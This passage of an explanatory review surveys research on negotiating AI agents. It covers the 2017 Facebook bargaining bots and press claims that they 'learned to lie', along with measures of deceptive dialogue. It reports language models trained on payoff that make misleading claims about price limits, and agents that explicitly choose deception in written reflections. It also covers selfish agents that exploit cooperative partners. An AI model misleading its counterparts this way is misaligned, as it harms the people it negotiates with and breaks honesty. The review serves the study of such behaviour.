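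None of this would show whether the partner actually formed a false belief. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, proposed a way to measure that and applied it to the same bargaining game, with language models as the players. They describe the truth as a list of yes-or-no facts, estimate what the listener believes about each fact before and after the conversation, and calculate:

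belief misalignment = (distance from the truth afterwards − distance from the truth beforehand) / number of messages from the speaker

Suppose Ben has no use for the hats. Ann first thinks there is a 50 percent chance that he values them, and after he sends one message demanding them, she thinks the chance is 90 percent. Her distance from the truth has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, so the misalignment is 0.4. A message that corrected her would give a negative number. The measure doesn't require a false statement, so it is well suited to measuring feigned interest.

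Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were, and belief misalignment matched their ratings better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79. The bargaining game had the lowest average belief misalignment of the study's four tasks but the highest share of messages that a judging model classified as deceptive, so the choice of measure matters. Belief misalignment also relies on a language model's guesses about what a trusting listener would think.

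Telling the models to maximize their own score in this game markedly reduced belief misalignment compared with their default behaviour, which complicates the 2017 story. These models were instructed rather than trained to maximize their score, and the researchers observed that most of them played the game badly and rather literally. Still, the result suggests that pursuing a high score in this game does not by itself lead a model that is fluent in English to mislead its partner.

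### How the claim spread

Most reports in June 2017 repeated the announcement, often in stronger words. IBTimes UK ended its headline, *Facebook taught AI to negotiate, compromise like humans*, with "and then it started to lie". AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017) called the bots "sneaky" but kept the announcement's remark that people regularly use the same tactic. "Lying" is a poor description of the published example, in which the agent made no false statement.

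Axios' *Facebook unveils a chatbot that can bluff and negotiate* repeated the claim that the agents had learned to deceive. It also quoted an outside researcher, Alex Rudnicky of Carnegie Mellon University, who found it interesting that a bot could work through complex human behaviour "without having to truly understand what the complication is about". His comment is hard to reconcile with the idea of an agent reasoning about its opponent's beliefs.

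A Quartz article, reposted on Slashdot as *Facebook Built an AI System That Learned To Lie*, said the system had learned "specifically, lying". It also included the most useful caveat, that Facebook wasn't sure whether the system had learned the trick from the human negotiators or found it by accident. Lewis and colleagues express no such doubt in their paper.

The academic literature on AI deception omits this doubt. Park and colleagues write in their 2023 survey that the AI had a "deceptive plan" to feign interest in items so that it could later "pretend to compromise", and that the researchers "admitted" this. Their only evidence is the 2017 paper, and they do not mention the missing rates or the possibility of copying. Their definition requires deception to be systematic, but one dialogue and the word "numerous" do not establish that it was. They were more thorough with Cicero and searched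 the game transcripts themselves.

### Training language models to bargain for profit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) ran the kind of comparison the Facebook experiment lacked, using language models that haggled over the price of everyday goods. The seller has a minimum price and the buyer a maximum, and the gap between them is the surplus. In each round both sides send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they haven't agreed by the last round, both get nothing.

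In some games both sides knew each other's limits, in some only the buyer or only the seller knew the other's, and in some neither did. A player who didn't know the other's limit received only the range it fell in. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the conversation and both limits, and had it rate honesty and credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means an outright lie about one's limit, 1 means misleading claims, 2 means withholding information without misleading, and higher scores mean increasing openness. A credulity score of 0 means ignoring or questioning everything the other side says, and 4 means trusting it even against one's own interest.

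The researchers first tested five models without further training. When only one side knew both limits, its honesty scores averaged 1.0 to 1.3, and the other side's credulity scores averaged 2.2 to 2.7. Yet the better-informed side got the worse deal. When only the seller knew both limits, the buyer's share exceeded the seller's by 17 to 41 percent of the surplus, depending on the model.

The offers explain much of this. Players who didn't know the other side's limit opened with a price beyond it about two thirds of the time, compared with 5 to 7 percent when they knew it. They made larger concessions afterwards but still came out ahead. Not knowing the limit led them to make extreme demands, which helped them, much as in the greedy-opening explanation for Facebook's agents. The informed side's misleading messages gave it no such advantage. A misleading message and a good score can therefore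 occur in the same negotiation without one causing the other.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning. The reward was the model's own share of the surplus, and honesty was neither rewarded nor penalised. A small penalty discouraged the model from drifting from its original behaviour, which served much the same purpose as Facebook's interleaved imitation updates. As at Facebook, the practice partner was a frozen copy of the original model. The researchers used two training methods, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each update, and compared each trained model with the original in the same scenarios. The table gives results for each model's training condition, in which it knew both limits and its partner didn't.

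| Trained role | Method | Price shift in its favour, as a share of the surplus | Change in honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 |

If a seller would accept $1 for a bag of rice and a buyer would pay $2, a shift of 0.45 moves the price by 45 cents. The untrained model's honesty score averaged about 2, so training moved it from withholding information towards making misleading claims. The seller trained with CISPO raised the average price above the most the buyer should have paid, so buyers who agreed to a deal lost money on average. Its rate of closing deals was also 28 percentage points lower.

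Prices shifted in the same direction for goods costing up to $10,000, and honesty fell in every price range. But when one model learned to play both roles against itself, and neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell more than the buyer's. The seller's dropped by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO, while the buyer's did not change measurably with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO.

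This evidence that training on payoff alone can make a bargaining agent less honest is much better than the 2017 dialogue, because it includes a baseline, a measure, and hundreds of paired trials. The penalty for drifting did not prevent the change, but its weight was only 0.001, and a heavier penalty might have prevented it.

The size of the effect is less certain, because it depends on a judge that may score hard bargaining as dishonesty. In one example, the buyer could pay at most $6.17 for salt, and the seller would accept as little as $4.52. The trained seller asked for $7.00 and wrote that it wanted a fair price for both parties. The judge gave this message 0 for honesty, the score for an outright lie about the seller's limit, but gave the untrained model 2 for a similarly bland message with a lower price. The paper prints only the first-round messages for this example, and the seller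 may have lied in the second round. But "fair" is vague, and the printed messages differ mainly in price.

The human check was also small. One of the researchers rated 20 negotiations and agreed exactly with GPT-5.2 on 27 percent of the scores. The researcher was stricter on average, so GPT-5.2 was probably not too harsh overall, but its individual scores were not reliable. The comparison between experiments is more reliable, because a second judging model from another company rescored every trial and ranked the experiments by honesty in almost the same order.

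Removing the messages separated the effect of the agents' words from the effect of their prices more directly. Without messages, the CISPO-trained buyer lost almost all of its advantage, which suggests that its words mattered. The GRPO-trained buyer got nearly the same prices with or without them. The CISPO-trained seller still got high prices when it made a deal, but where only the buyer knew both limits, its rate of agreement fell from 63 to 2.5 percent. Some of these agents had learned to use misleading language to their advantage, while others had mostly learned to name tougher prices.

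Rewards can also reduce deception. Abdulhai and colleagues trained a language model to persuade buyers to visit a house, with a reward that penalized belief misalignment. Its misalignment was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for a standard version of the model, but its average task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

The results for Qwen make it more plausible that reward pushed Facebook's agents towards deception, but they can't confirm that it did. Before it was trained to bargain, Qwen had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, including plenty about haggling and bluffing, whereas Facebook's network had only the 5,808 dialogues. The opportunities for deception were also different. A judge can check whether a player has misstated a price limit, but a demand for worthless books is ambiguous.

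Models also seem to lie more when they bargain over a single issue such as price. In *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of language models in realistic negotiations, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had a lying rate of 6.4 percent with several issues to trade off and 46.8 percent with only one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates were 23.3 and 50.4 percent. Facebook's game has several issues, so lying is probably less common there than in haggling over price.

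*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes a record of what the agents wrote about their own strategies, which the 2017 experiment also lacked. Two language models with private strengths and weaknesses bid against each other for a client's contract. After one session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, without any change to the underlying network. An auditing model compared the agent's statements with its private profile.

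When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions before revising their instructions, and in 90 to 98 percent afterwards. The share of turns containing deception rose more clearly, from 36–64 percent to 48–78 percent. The models were already deceiving in most sessions before they had learned anything from competing, so the experiment shows an increase in deception rather than the spontaneous emergence that Ying and colleagues describe.

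When the researchers let the agents reflect in writing without steering them towards honesty or deception, Gemini 2.5 Pro explicitly chose deception in 80 percent of turns and Qwen3-Max in 60 percent. These reflections may not reveal everything that drives a model's behaviour, but they are evidence of a plan to mislead. Facebook's network produced only its side of the conversation and a final split, so researchers would have to infer any plan from how the agent's demands changed with its values.

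## Selfish and cooperative agents that had to invent their own signals

Facebook's network learned its English from people, so its words had meanings before it began to bargain for points. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues at DeepMind rebuilt the bargaining task for agents that had no human dialogues to copy and no shared language. They rewarded some agents only for their own points and others for the points of both players.

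### Binding proposals and free symbols

The agents divide a pile of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own hidden values, from 0 to 10 points per item. On its turn, an agent either accepts its partner's latest proposal, which ends the game, or makes a new one. If they run out of turns without a deal, both score zero. The researchers first set a limit of ten turns, but one agent could stall until near the end and make a lopsided offer that its partner had to accept or get nothing. So they chose a random limit of between four and ten turns for each game.

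The agents communicate through two channels. The proposal channel shows an agent the division that its partner has just proposed. A proposal binds the agent that makes it, because if the partner accepts, that division determines both agents' rewards. The linguistic channel carries strings of up to six symbols from a set of eleven. The symbols start with no meaning, and the messages are cheap talk, so they need not match the sender's proposal.

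Cao and colleagues ran the game with one channel open, with both, and with neither. When they closed the proposal channel, the agents still made proposals but couldn't see each other's, so an agent that accepted a proposal did so without knowing its terms.

A selfish agent's reward was its own score. A cooperative agent's reward ("prosocial" in the paper) was the sum of both players' scores, so it gained when an item went to the player who valued it more. Both agents in a pair started from scratch and learned at the same time using REINFORCE, the method Facebook had used.

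### What the channels added

The researchers measured the two agents' combined score as a fraction of the highest combined score possible for that pile. They averaged the results over 20 training runs.

| Agents | Symbols only | Both channels | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Cooperative | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents bargained well when they could see each other's proposals. Each got more than half of what the whole pile was worth to it, and the two did about equally well. Adding symbols to the proposals made no visible difference, and the middle half of games scored between 0.81 and 0.95 with or without them. Selfish agents that could exchange only symbols did no better than those that could not communicate at all.

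A selfish pair can score about 0.75 without bargaining. An item is worth 5 points on average to a given agent, and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. An agent that takes the whole pile therefore collects about 73 percent of the best combined score. This is roughly what happened in the symbols-only games, where one agent or the other took everything.

The cooperative agents also score high without communication, for a similar reason. If an agent keeps every item it values at 5 or more and leaves the rest, the pair gets about 93 percent of the maximum without either agent knowing the other's values. Communication could add only the remaining few percentage points, and the symbols added most of those.

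A cooperative reward can also raise the combined score when agents have no invented signals. In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) trained agents to negotiate over six contract clauses by exchanging visible offers. Their cooperative agents earned points only for deals that benefited both sides and that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. Pairs of these agents averaged a combined 1.31 out of a possible 1.40, compared with 1.23 for selfish pairs.

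The results are less clear in the version of DeepMind's game with a fixed limit of ten turns. Selfish agents scored 0.74 with symbols but only 0.23 with no communication. The symbols may have helped the agents decide which of them would take the pile, or the silent agents may have failed for some other reason. Comparisons like this are weak evidence of communication in any case. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) warn in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that a channel can help agents learn even if they never use it to tell each other anything.

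### Reading the messages

To test what the messages contained, Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each agent's private values from the symbols exchanged in a game and the contents of the pile. With cooperative agents, it predicted the second agent's values correctly 81 percent of the time. Its accuracy was 25 percent with selfish agents and 20 percent with blank inputs. The small excess over 20 percent may not come from the symbols, because agents can also leak information through the number of turns they take.

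The first agent's values were almost unreadable, at 26 percent for cooperative agents and 21 percent for selfish ones. The cooperative agents had divided the work, so that the second agent described what it wanted and the first used that description to work out a good split.

In one game, the pile held four peppers, five cherries and a strawberry. The first agent sent the same symbol six times on each of its turns, and its first hidden proposal claimed the cherries and the strawberry. The strawberry was worth 9 points to the first agent and 10 to the second, which replied with a more varied string of symbols. The first agent then dropped its claim to the strawberry, which gave the two agents the highest combined score available.

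Selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol, whatever was in the pile. The guessing network predicted their accepted proposals 94 percent of the time, but it did just as well without the messages, because these agents claimed everything on every turn.

### Partners with name-tags

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent against a community of ten, in which either one or five were cooperative and the rest were selfish. In some runs, each partner had a name-tag that identified it to the agent. The researchers then tested the agent against only the cooperative partners.

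Name-tags helped selfish agents exploit cooperative partners. In a community with one cooperative member, a selfish agent that moved first and could see proposals took 81 percent of the points available to it without tags and 96 percent with them. With five cooperative members, its share rose from 82 to 100 percent. It did not need to lie, because a cooperative partner shares in its opponent's points and so has little reason to refuse a greedy proposal. Sunder and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with selfish agents averaging 0.73 and their cooperative partners 0.55.

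For cooperative agents, the tags had mixed effects. A working language appeared in only one setting, with five cooperative partners and no tags. Cao and colleagues suspect that tags let agents identify the cooperative partners directly, so the agents learned to ignore the messages. Even where a language appeared, the partners used the symbols in largely unrelated ways, although they were all talking to the same agent.

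### Why a listener stops listening

The standard explanation for empty signals comes from economics. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender whose message influences a decision that affects both sender and receiver. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture covers the most common version, with an adviser and a decision-maker.

The adviser knows a number t, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker doesn't know t, but hears the adviser's message and then picks a number y. The decision-maker wants y to equal t, and loses (y − t)². The adviser wants y to be somewhat higher than t, and loses (y − t − b)², where b is the adviser's bias. Both know b.

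If the decision-maker believed every report, the adviser would report t + b and get exactly the decision they wanted. If the decision-maker subtracted b from the report, the adviser would add 2b instead, so precise reports can't be trusted. There is always an equilibrium, known as babbling, in which the decision-maker ignores the adviser and picks 1/2. An ignored adviser has no reason to say anything informative, so neither side gains by changing its behaviour.

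Vaguer messages can survive, however. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", depending on whether t is below some threshold c. The decision-maker picks the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "low" and (1 + c)/2 after "high". The adviser will keep to the threshold only if the two decisions are equally good for them when t is exactly c. The decision they would like, c + b, must then lie halfway between the two:

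c + b = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the threshold is 0.3, so "low" leads to a decision of 0.15 and "high" to 0.65. If t is 0.25, the adviser would like a decision of 0.35. "High" is so vague that exaggerating would overshoot this by 0.30, while "low" falls short by only 0.20, so the adviser tells the truth.

A smaller bias b allows finer messages, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into more intervals, each 4b wider than the one below it. As the bias grows, the threshold falls until it reaches zero at a bias of 1/4. From there on, babbling is the only equilibrium. The lecturer compares this to asking job applicants whether they are good workers. They all say yes, so the employer learns nothing.

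Crawford and Sobel conclude that signals become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar. In their model, some information gets through whenever the bias is below 1/4. Cao and colleagues overstate this result when they cite the theory as predicting no communication once the agents' interests diverge by any finite amount.

The 1/4 limit also applies only to a single message in one direction. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) show in *Straight Talk* that a long conversation can improve on a single message for biases from 1/8 up to 1/√8 (about 0.35). DeepMind's agents exchanged messages over several turns, and both lost if they failed to agree, so the theory does not rule out useful communication between them.

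### Did the agents fail to learn?

The rules of the symbols-only game largely explain why selfish agents communicated nothing. Suppose one agent signals honestly that it values cherries. A selfish partner has no use for this information, because the first agent can't see the proposal it is accepting, so the partner has no reason to leave it any cherries. A message about the proposal itself would be no more useful, because every sender gains by making its offer sound generous and the listener therefore has no reason to believe it.

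The games with both channels open are a fairer test, because the agents could see the proposals and add to them with symbols. Selfish agents gained nothing obvious from the symbols there either. But the cooperative agents also did worse with both channels (0.92) than with symbols alone (0.99), although they could have matched that score by ignoring the proposals. Cao and colleagues attribute this to difficulties in training. If training could fail when the agents' interests were identical, it could also have failed for selfish agents that had something to gain from talking.

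Inventing a language is hard even for cooperative agents, because each has to learn from another whose behaviour keeps changing. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* describes a simple case in which two agents would both benefit from communicating. At first the speaker's signals have no settled meaning, so the listener gets no information from them. The agents learn that communicating is useless before they might have hit on a shared meaning by chance.

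Natasha Jaques and colleagues, whose work Lazaridou and Baroni survey, also found that selfish agents in a different set of games failed to use cheap talk. When they added a reward for messages that changed what other agents did, the agents coordinated better and earned more in total. The agents had therefore probably failed at first partly because they hadn't learned how to use the messages. But the added reward also gave them a new reason to communicate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effects of learning and incentives.

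There is also evidence against the training explanation. DeepMind's cooperative agents learned to use the symbols with the same kind of network and training method, so the channel was learnable. Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues examined the selfish agents' failure in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021). In a simple test that involved masking proposals, the agent that moved first learned to hide its own. Hiding a proposal is much easier to learn than a language, which suggests that this agent did better when its partner couldn't see its proposal.

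Noukhovitch and colleagues also found that selfish agents did communicate after a change to the rule for ending the game. In a separate sender-receiver game, agents trained with standard methods could learn to communicate even when their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated more when their interests overlapped more. This result fits Crawford and Sobel's model much better than it fits Cao and colleagues' suggestion that language requires cooperation.

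An attempt to reproduce the original symbols-only result failed, even with help from Cao and colleagues, so the exact figures from those games deserve less weight. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) makes a weaker, more defensible claim that meaningful communication may emerge when agents cooperate but not when they compete fully or manipulate one another. Cao and colleagues suspect that selfish agents would do better in repeated games, where they could punish a partner whose words and proposals didn't match. DeepMind later studied punishment for broken agreements in Diplomacy.

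### Deception needs a listener who believes

Comparing this experiment with Facebook's suggests when rewarding agents for their own scores might lead to deception, though neither group tested this.

Facebook's practice partner imitated generally honest people, so it had some reason to treat a demand for hats as a sign that the other player valued them. Because it was frozen, it could never learn otherwise. DeepMind's agents could both adapt, so if one had found a symbol that won concessions by misleading its partner, the other could have learned to ignore it.

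The selfish agents' symbols had no meaning that could be true or false, so the agents deceived nobody, even under Kenton and colleagues' definition of deception, which doesn't require intent. This didn't make them more honest, and they still tried to take the whole pile.

The economic model supports this reasoning. In the example with "low" and "high", the adviser has a motive to exaggerate but never fools the decision-maker, who knows what "high" means. A listener can be systematically fooled only if they haven't adjusted to the sender's incentives. A frozen network can't adjust, and a person meeting a bargaining agent for the first time may not know to.

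The argument applies to the symbols but not to the visible proposals, which had a clear meaning from the start. An agent can still feign interest through a binding proposal. DeepMind's selfish agents opened with high demands and then conceded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first agent's final reward was 0.24 lower than its opening proposal would have given it, and the second agent's was 0.18 lower.

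In one game, an agent that valued strawberries at 1 point each opened by asking for four, although the pile held only one. That looks more like indiscriminate greed than a bluff. The researchers measured how much the agents reduced their demands after their opening proposals, but not how often they demanded items worthless to them, so the doubts about Facebook's dialogue apply here too.

Facebook's agents also differed from DeepMind's in ways unrelated to trust, including their use of rollouts. A direct test would use one game in which words have fixed meanings and vary only whether the practice partner keeps learning. If the argument is right, feigned interest should win concessions from a partner that has stopped learning, but gradually stop working on one that continues to learn.

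### Changing the objective for language models

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls invented codes typically undesirable in agents built from language models, because people need to be able to follow what the agents tell each other. Researchers can still vary how far the agents' interests conflict, as Cao and colleagues did, while letting them speak English.

Liao and colleagues did this in their self-play experiments with GPT-3.5 on the books, hats and balls game. They set each player's reward to

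R = X + λY

where X is the player's own score and Y is the other player's. With λ = 1 the players share a goal, and with λ = 0 each wants only its own points, as in the original game. With λ = −1 the game is strictly competitive, and anything one player gains the other loses. In that last case, fully rational players have no use for talk, since information that helps one of them must hurt the other.

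Training worked for the first two objectives. Against a copy of itself, the cooperative model's average reward rose from 0.7 to 12.1 out of a possible 15, and the self-interested model's rose from 0.4 to 5.8 out of a possible 7.5. The cooperative model also improved with human partners, from 4.6 to 11.6. During training, the cooperative model's conversations grew longer and the self-interested model's grew shorter. The cooperative model often told its partner exactly what each item was worth to it.

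Under strict competition, the model learned to submit the items that its opponent should receive instead of its own. Copies of the model could reach agreements with each other because they shared this habit, but about 95 percent of negotiations failed in preliminary games with people. The training method probably encouraged the habit. Winning games were so rare that the researchers also kept games with a score of zero if the players had agreed on a split, so the model learned from agreements as well as victories.

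To measure honesty, Liao and colleagues had GPT-4 check each message for lies about an item's value, proposals for impossible splits, and contradictions of what the players had agreed. During training, the share of messages with these faults fell from 27 to 6 percent for the self-interested model and from 24 to 4 percent for the cooperative one. The researchers checked 100 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 92 of them.

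Liao and colleagues contrast this fall with the 2017 experiment, which they say found that self-play increased lying, although Lewis and colleagues never reported a rate. The fall is real but hard to interpret, because the measure counts mistakes as well as lies. The untrained model often invented items or lost track of its own values, and training on successful games would remove such errors whether or not the model became more honest. The rate also fell by about the same amount under both objectives, which suggests that much of the change came from fewer mistakes.

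The check would also miss most feigned interest. A model that asked for hats worth nothing to it and later gave them up would pass, as long as it never misstated their value and its final proposal matched the deal. Liao and colleagues give no figures on faulty messages for the strictly competitive model, which had the least reason of the three to tell its partner the truth.

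## Learning agents that could sign contracts

Two players with strictly opposed interests have no reason to talk, but when there is a third player, two can team up against the other. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind asked why learning agents fail to form such alliances, and whether contracts would help. In the games they studied, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so an alliance can gain only at an outsider's expense. Unlike the Diplomacy agents of Kramár and colleagues, these agents kept learning while they made agreements.

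### Alliances that fail without a lie

In a social dilemma, two players would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. The standard definition uses four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets S (for "sucker") and the other gets T (for "temptation"). R must be higher than both P and S, and players must have a motive to defect, which can be greed or fear. Greed means that T > R, so a player does better by exploiting a cooperative partner. Fear means that P > S, so a player who expects the partner to defect does better by defecting too.

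In some classic games, players have only one of these motives, as Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In their version of Chicken, R is 3, T is 4, S is 1 and P is 0, so players defect only out of greed. In Stag Hunt, R is 4, T is 3, S is 0 and P is 1, so they defect only out of fear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players have both motives.

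An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma that arises between two players in a larger game because of how the others are playing. One example from Hughes and colleagues is Matching, in which three players each pick 0 or 1. If all three pick the same number, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, the odd one out gets nothing and the other two get 1/2 each.

Suppose Ann and Ben play against Carl, who always picks 0. The table gives Ann's payoff first and Ben's second.

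| | Ben picks 1 | Ben picks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann picks 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| Ann picks 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

Ann and Ben do best if they ally and both pick 1, which leaves Carl with nothing. Hughes and colleagues simulated two independent learners in this position, each gradually shifting towards whichever number earned it more. Unless the learners started out committed to the alliance, they ended up copying Carl, the stubborn player, and earned 1/3 each.

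This happens because picking 0 gives Ann a higher expected payoff unless Ben is certain to pick 1. If Ben picks 1 with probability y, Ann can expect y/2 from picking 1 and y/2 + (1 − y)/3 from picking 0, a difference of (1 − y)/3. When y is 0.9, the difference is only about 0.03, but it still pushes Ann towards 0. Her shift makes picking 1 riskier for Ben, so he shifts towards 0 as well.

Neither Ann nor Ben can gain by cheating. If Ann picks 1, Ben gets 1/2 whatever he does, so he wouldn't gain by promising to pick 1 and then picking 0. The learners couldn't make promises, but even a sincere promise would have solved the problem only if it made the other player completely certain. An agreement can therefore fail because the players can't rely on it, even if neither has lied.

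Greed causes the failure in another of their games, Odd One Out, where a player wins everything by picking a different number from the other two. Two learners facing a stubborn player could average 3/8 each if both copied it three quarters of the time. Instead, both learned never to copy it, so the stubborn player was always the odd one out and the learners got nothing.

To find out how common alliance dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 three-player games of this kind. If all three players make the same choice, each gets 1/3. Otherwise, the odd one out gets p for picking 1 or q for picking 0, where p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the other two share the rest. For each game, they tried 11 stubborn players, ranging from one that always picked 0 to one that always picked 1. In 54 percent of the games, at least one of these players created a social dilemma for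 the other two.

That proportion follows almost entirely from how the researchers generated the games. Under the definition, a dilemma is possible exactly when p and q are both below 1/3 or both above it. If p and q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56 percent. Alliance dilemmas are therefore common in this family of tiny symmetrical games, but the count is weak evidence of how common they are in competition generally.

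### Trading chips

Hughes and colleagues then moved to a longer game called Gifting, which they describe as a toy model of economic competition. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. After 15 turns all the original chips are gone, and whoever has received the most from others wins one point, split equally if there is a tie.

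Players can't keep their own chips, so giving one away doesn't directly hurt them, but it helps a rival. If everyone discards their chips, the game is a three-way draw worth 1/3 each. Two players who swap chips can draw with each other and get 1/2 each. But if Ann gives Ben a chip and he never gives one back, he can win the whole point and leave her with nothing, so both greed and fear discourage giving.

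Three independent learners quickly learned to throw away their chips, and this held on average over ten training runs. The researchers then replaced one learner with a simple program that copied whatever the first learner did. The first learner then learned to give chips to the copying program, and the two drew with each other. So the network could learn to give when its partner reliably gave back.

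Hughes and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning cannot create this kind of reciprocity from nothing. That is too broad, because the evidence rests on one standard learning method in one small game. The method also treats the other players as part of the environment, so an agent does not consider how its own generosity might change what they learn.

### What signing did

The researchers added a separate channel for contracts so that agents could commit to actions. At each step, an agent can offer nothing, or it can offer a contract that names a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. For example, Ann might offer to give Ben a chip if he gives one to her. They have a contract only if Ben makes exactly the same offer at the same step, and the game's software then blocks every action except the promised ones. All agents see the offers at the next step, so they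 can learn to coordinate.

One part of each agent's network chose moves in the game and another chose offers. Both parts learned from the points won in the game, so an agent earned nothing just for signing a contract.

When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they learned to sign with each other and consistently finished in a two-way draw, getting 1/2 each while the third got nothing. When all three could sign, they competed for partners and their rewards fluctuated. As training went on, they signed more contracts and threw away fewer chips.

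In 50 games played after training, players who signed more contracts tended to collect more chips. Hughes and colleagues take this as evidence that signing is advantageous, but a signed exchange of chips guarantees each side a chip, so some correlation was inevitable. The match between two signers and a non-signer is better evidence, because the signers clearly won.

The contracts changed who got the prize but did not make the three players richer as a group. The prize is always one point, so their average reward stays at 1/3 whether or not they sign. An alliance of this kind could equally be described as collusion against the third player. The flow of chips rises from zero once agents can make contracts. The researchers compare this flow to gross domestic product, though they advise taking the comparison "with a large grain of salt".

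Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out in *Get It in Writing* that contracts over actions also have a more general limitation, which is that agents sign them only if every signatory gains. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, but cleaning earns no reward. A selfish agent would never sign a contract to clean while the others eat. The designer would also have to program "clean the river" as an action that a contract could specify.

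Christoffersen and colleagues let agents agree to transfer reward instead. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Suppose they agree that anyone who defects pays the other 1.5. When only one defects, both then end up with −1.5. Cooperating now gives a player −1 rather than −1.5 if the other cooperates, and −1.5 rather than −2 if the other defects, so it is better either way. Agents can still choose any action, and the agreed payments happen automatically.

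Requiring identical offers creates a different difficulty, because agents must choose the same contract at the same time. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues separate proposing from committing. Each agent proposes only its own action, sees the others' proposals, and then decides whether to commit. If all commit, they must carry out their proposals, but if any agent declines, all can act freely. The learning method also accounts for how an agent's proposal affects the others' willingness to commit. In their tests, it outperformed independent learning and a version of the reward-transfer contracts.

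### Fines for broken contracts

In a further experiment, Hughes and colleagues tested a less drastic way to enforce promises than blocking every other action. They gave agents six steps in which to do what they had promised, but left them free to break the promise. If an agent missed the deadline, the game's software detected the breach and deducted one point, so no other agent had to notice the breach or give up anything to retaliate.

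The researchers set the fine for breaking a contract equal to the whole prize, so even an agent that won outright by breaking one contract would end up with zero, compared with 1/2 from a successful alliance.

An agent can avoid the fine by keeping its contracts, but also by never signing any. Early in training, agents act almost at random and often break their promises, so they learn that signing leads to fines. By the time they can play competently, they have stopped offering contracts. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues had the training software repeatedly pick a random contract between two agents that were free to sign, and make each agent offer it with a probability of at least one half. They removed this requirement when they tested the agents.

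At first, the agents threw away their chips and signed contracts promising to do so. These contracts were easy to keep. Later, the agents discovered contracts for exchanging chips and began to form two-player alliances. They gave fewer chips than agents under binding contracts. The researchers suggest this is because agents did not always keep their word, so some fear and greed remained.

Hughes and colleagues call these contracts "effectively binding", but they don't report how often agents broke them. They also tested only one size of fine, so it is unclear whether a smaller one would have worked. Still, the experiment shows that agents can learn to make useful agreements even when they are physically able to break them, provided that breaking them is heavily penalized.

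The designers supplied most of what made this possible, including the form of the contracts, the detection of breaches, the fine and the forced practice. The agents learned which contracts to offer, whom to offer them to, and how to avoid the fine. Hughes and colleagues leave open how a system of contracts could emerge without enforcement built in from outside.

In other experiments, the agents themselves do the punishing. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020) studied agents that foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. A taboo on the poisonous berries, enforced by other agents, helped the group learn to avoid them. When a harmless berry was also taboo, the agents learned faster and more reliably to punish violations and to comply, plausibly because they got more practice.

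The motive to punish may still come from the designers. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues gave each agent a component that learned which behaviour the group disapproved of, and a built-in motivation to punish that behaviour. The agents learned what to punish but did not have to discover a reason to punish. Another obstacle is that punishing can leave the punisher worse off. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts both the chance and the severity of punishment, so that agents waste less on punishments that do no good.

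### Contracts between language models

Language models can understand a contract without thousands of practice games, but they have similar trouble cooperating without enforcement. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas and told each to maximize its own points. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07. When they could propose and vote on contracts with automatic payments, the average rose to 0.80. When they had no contracts but played repeatedly with the same partner, it was 0.59.

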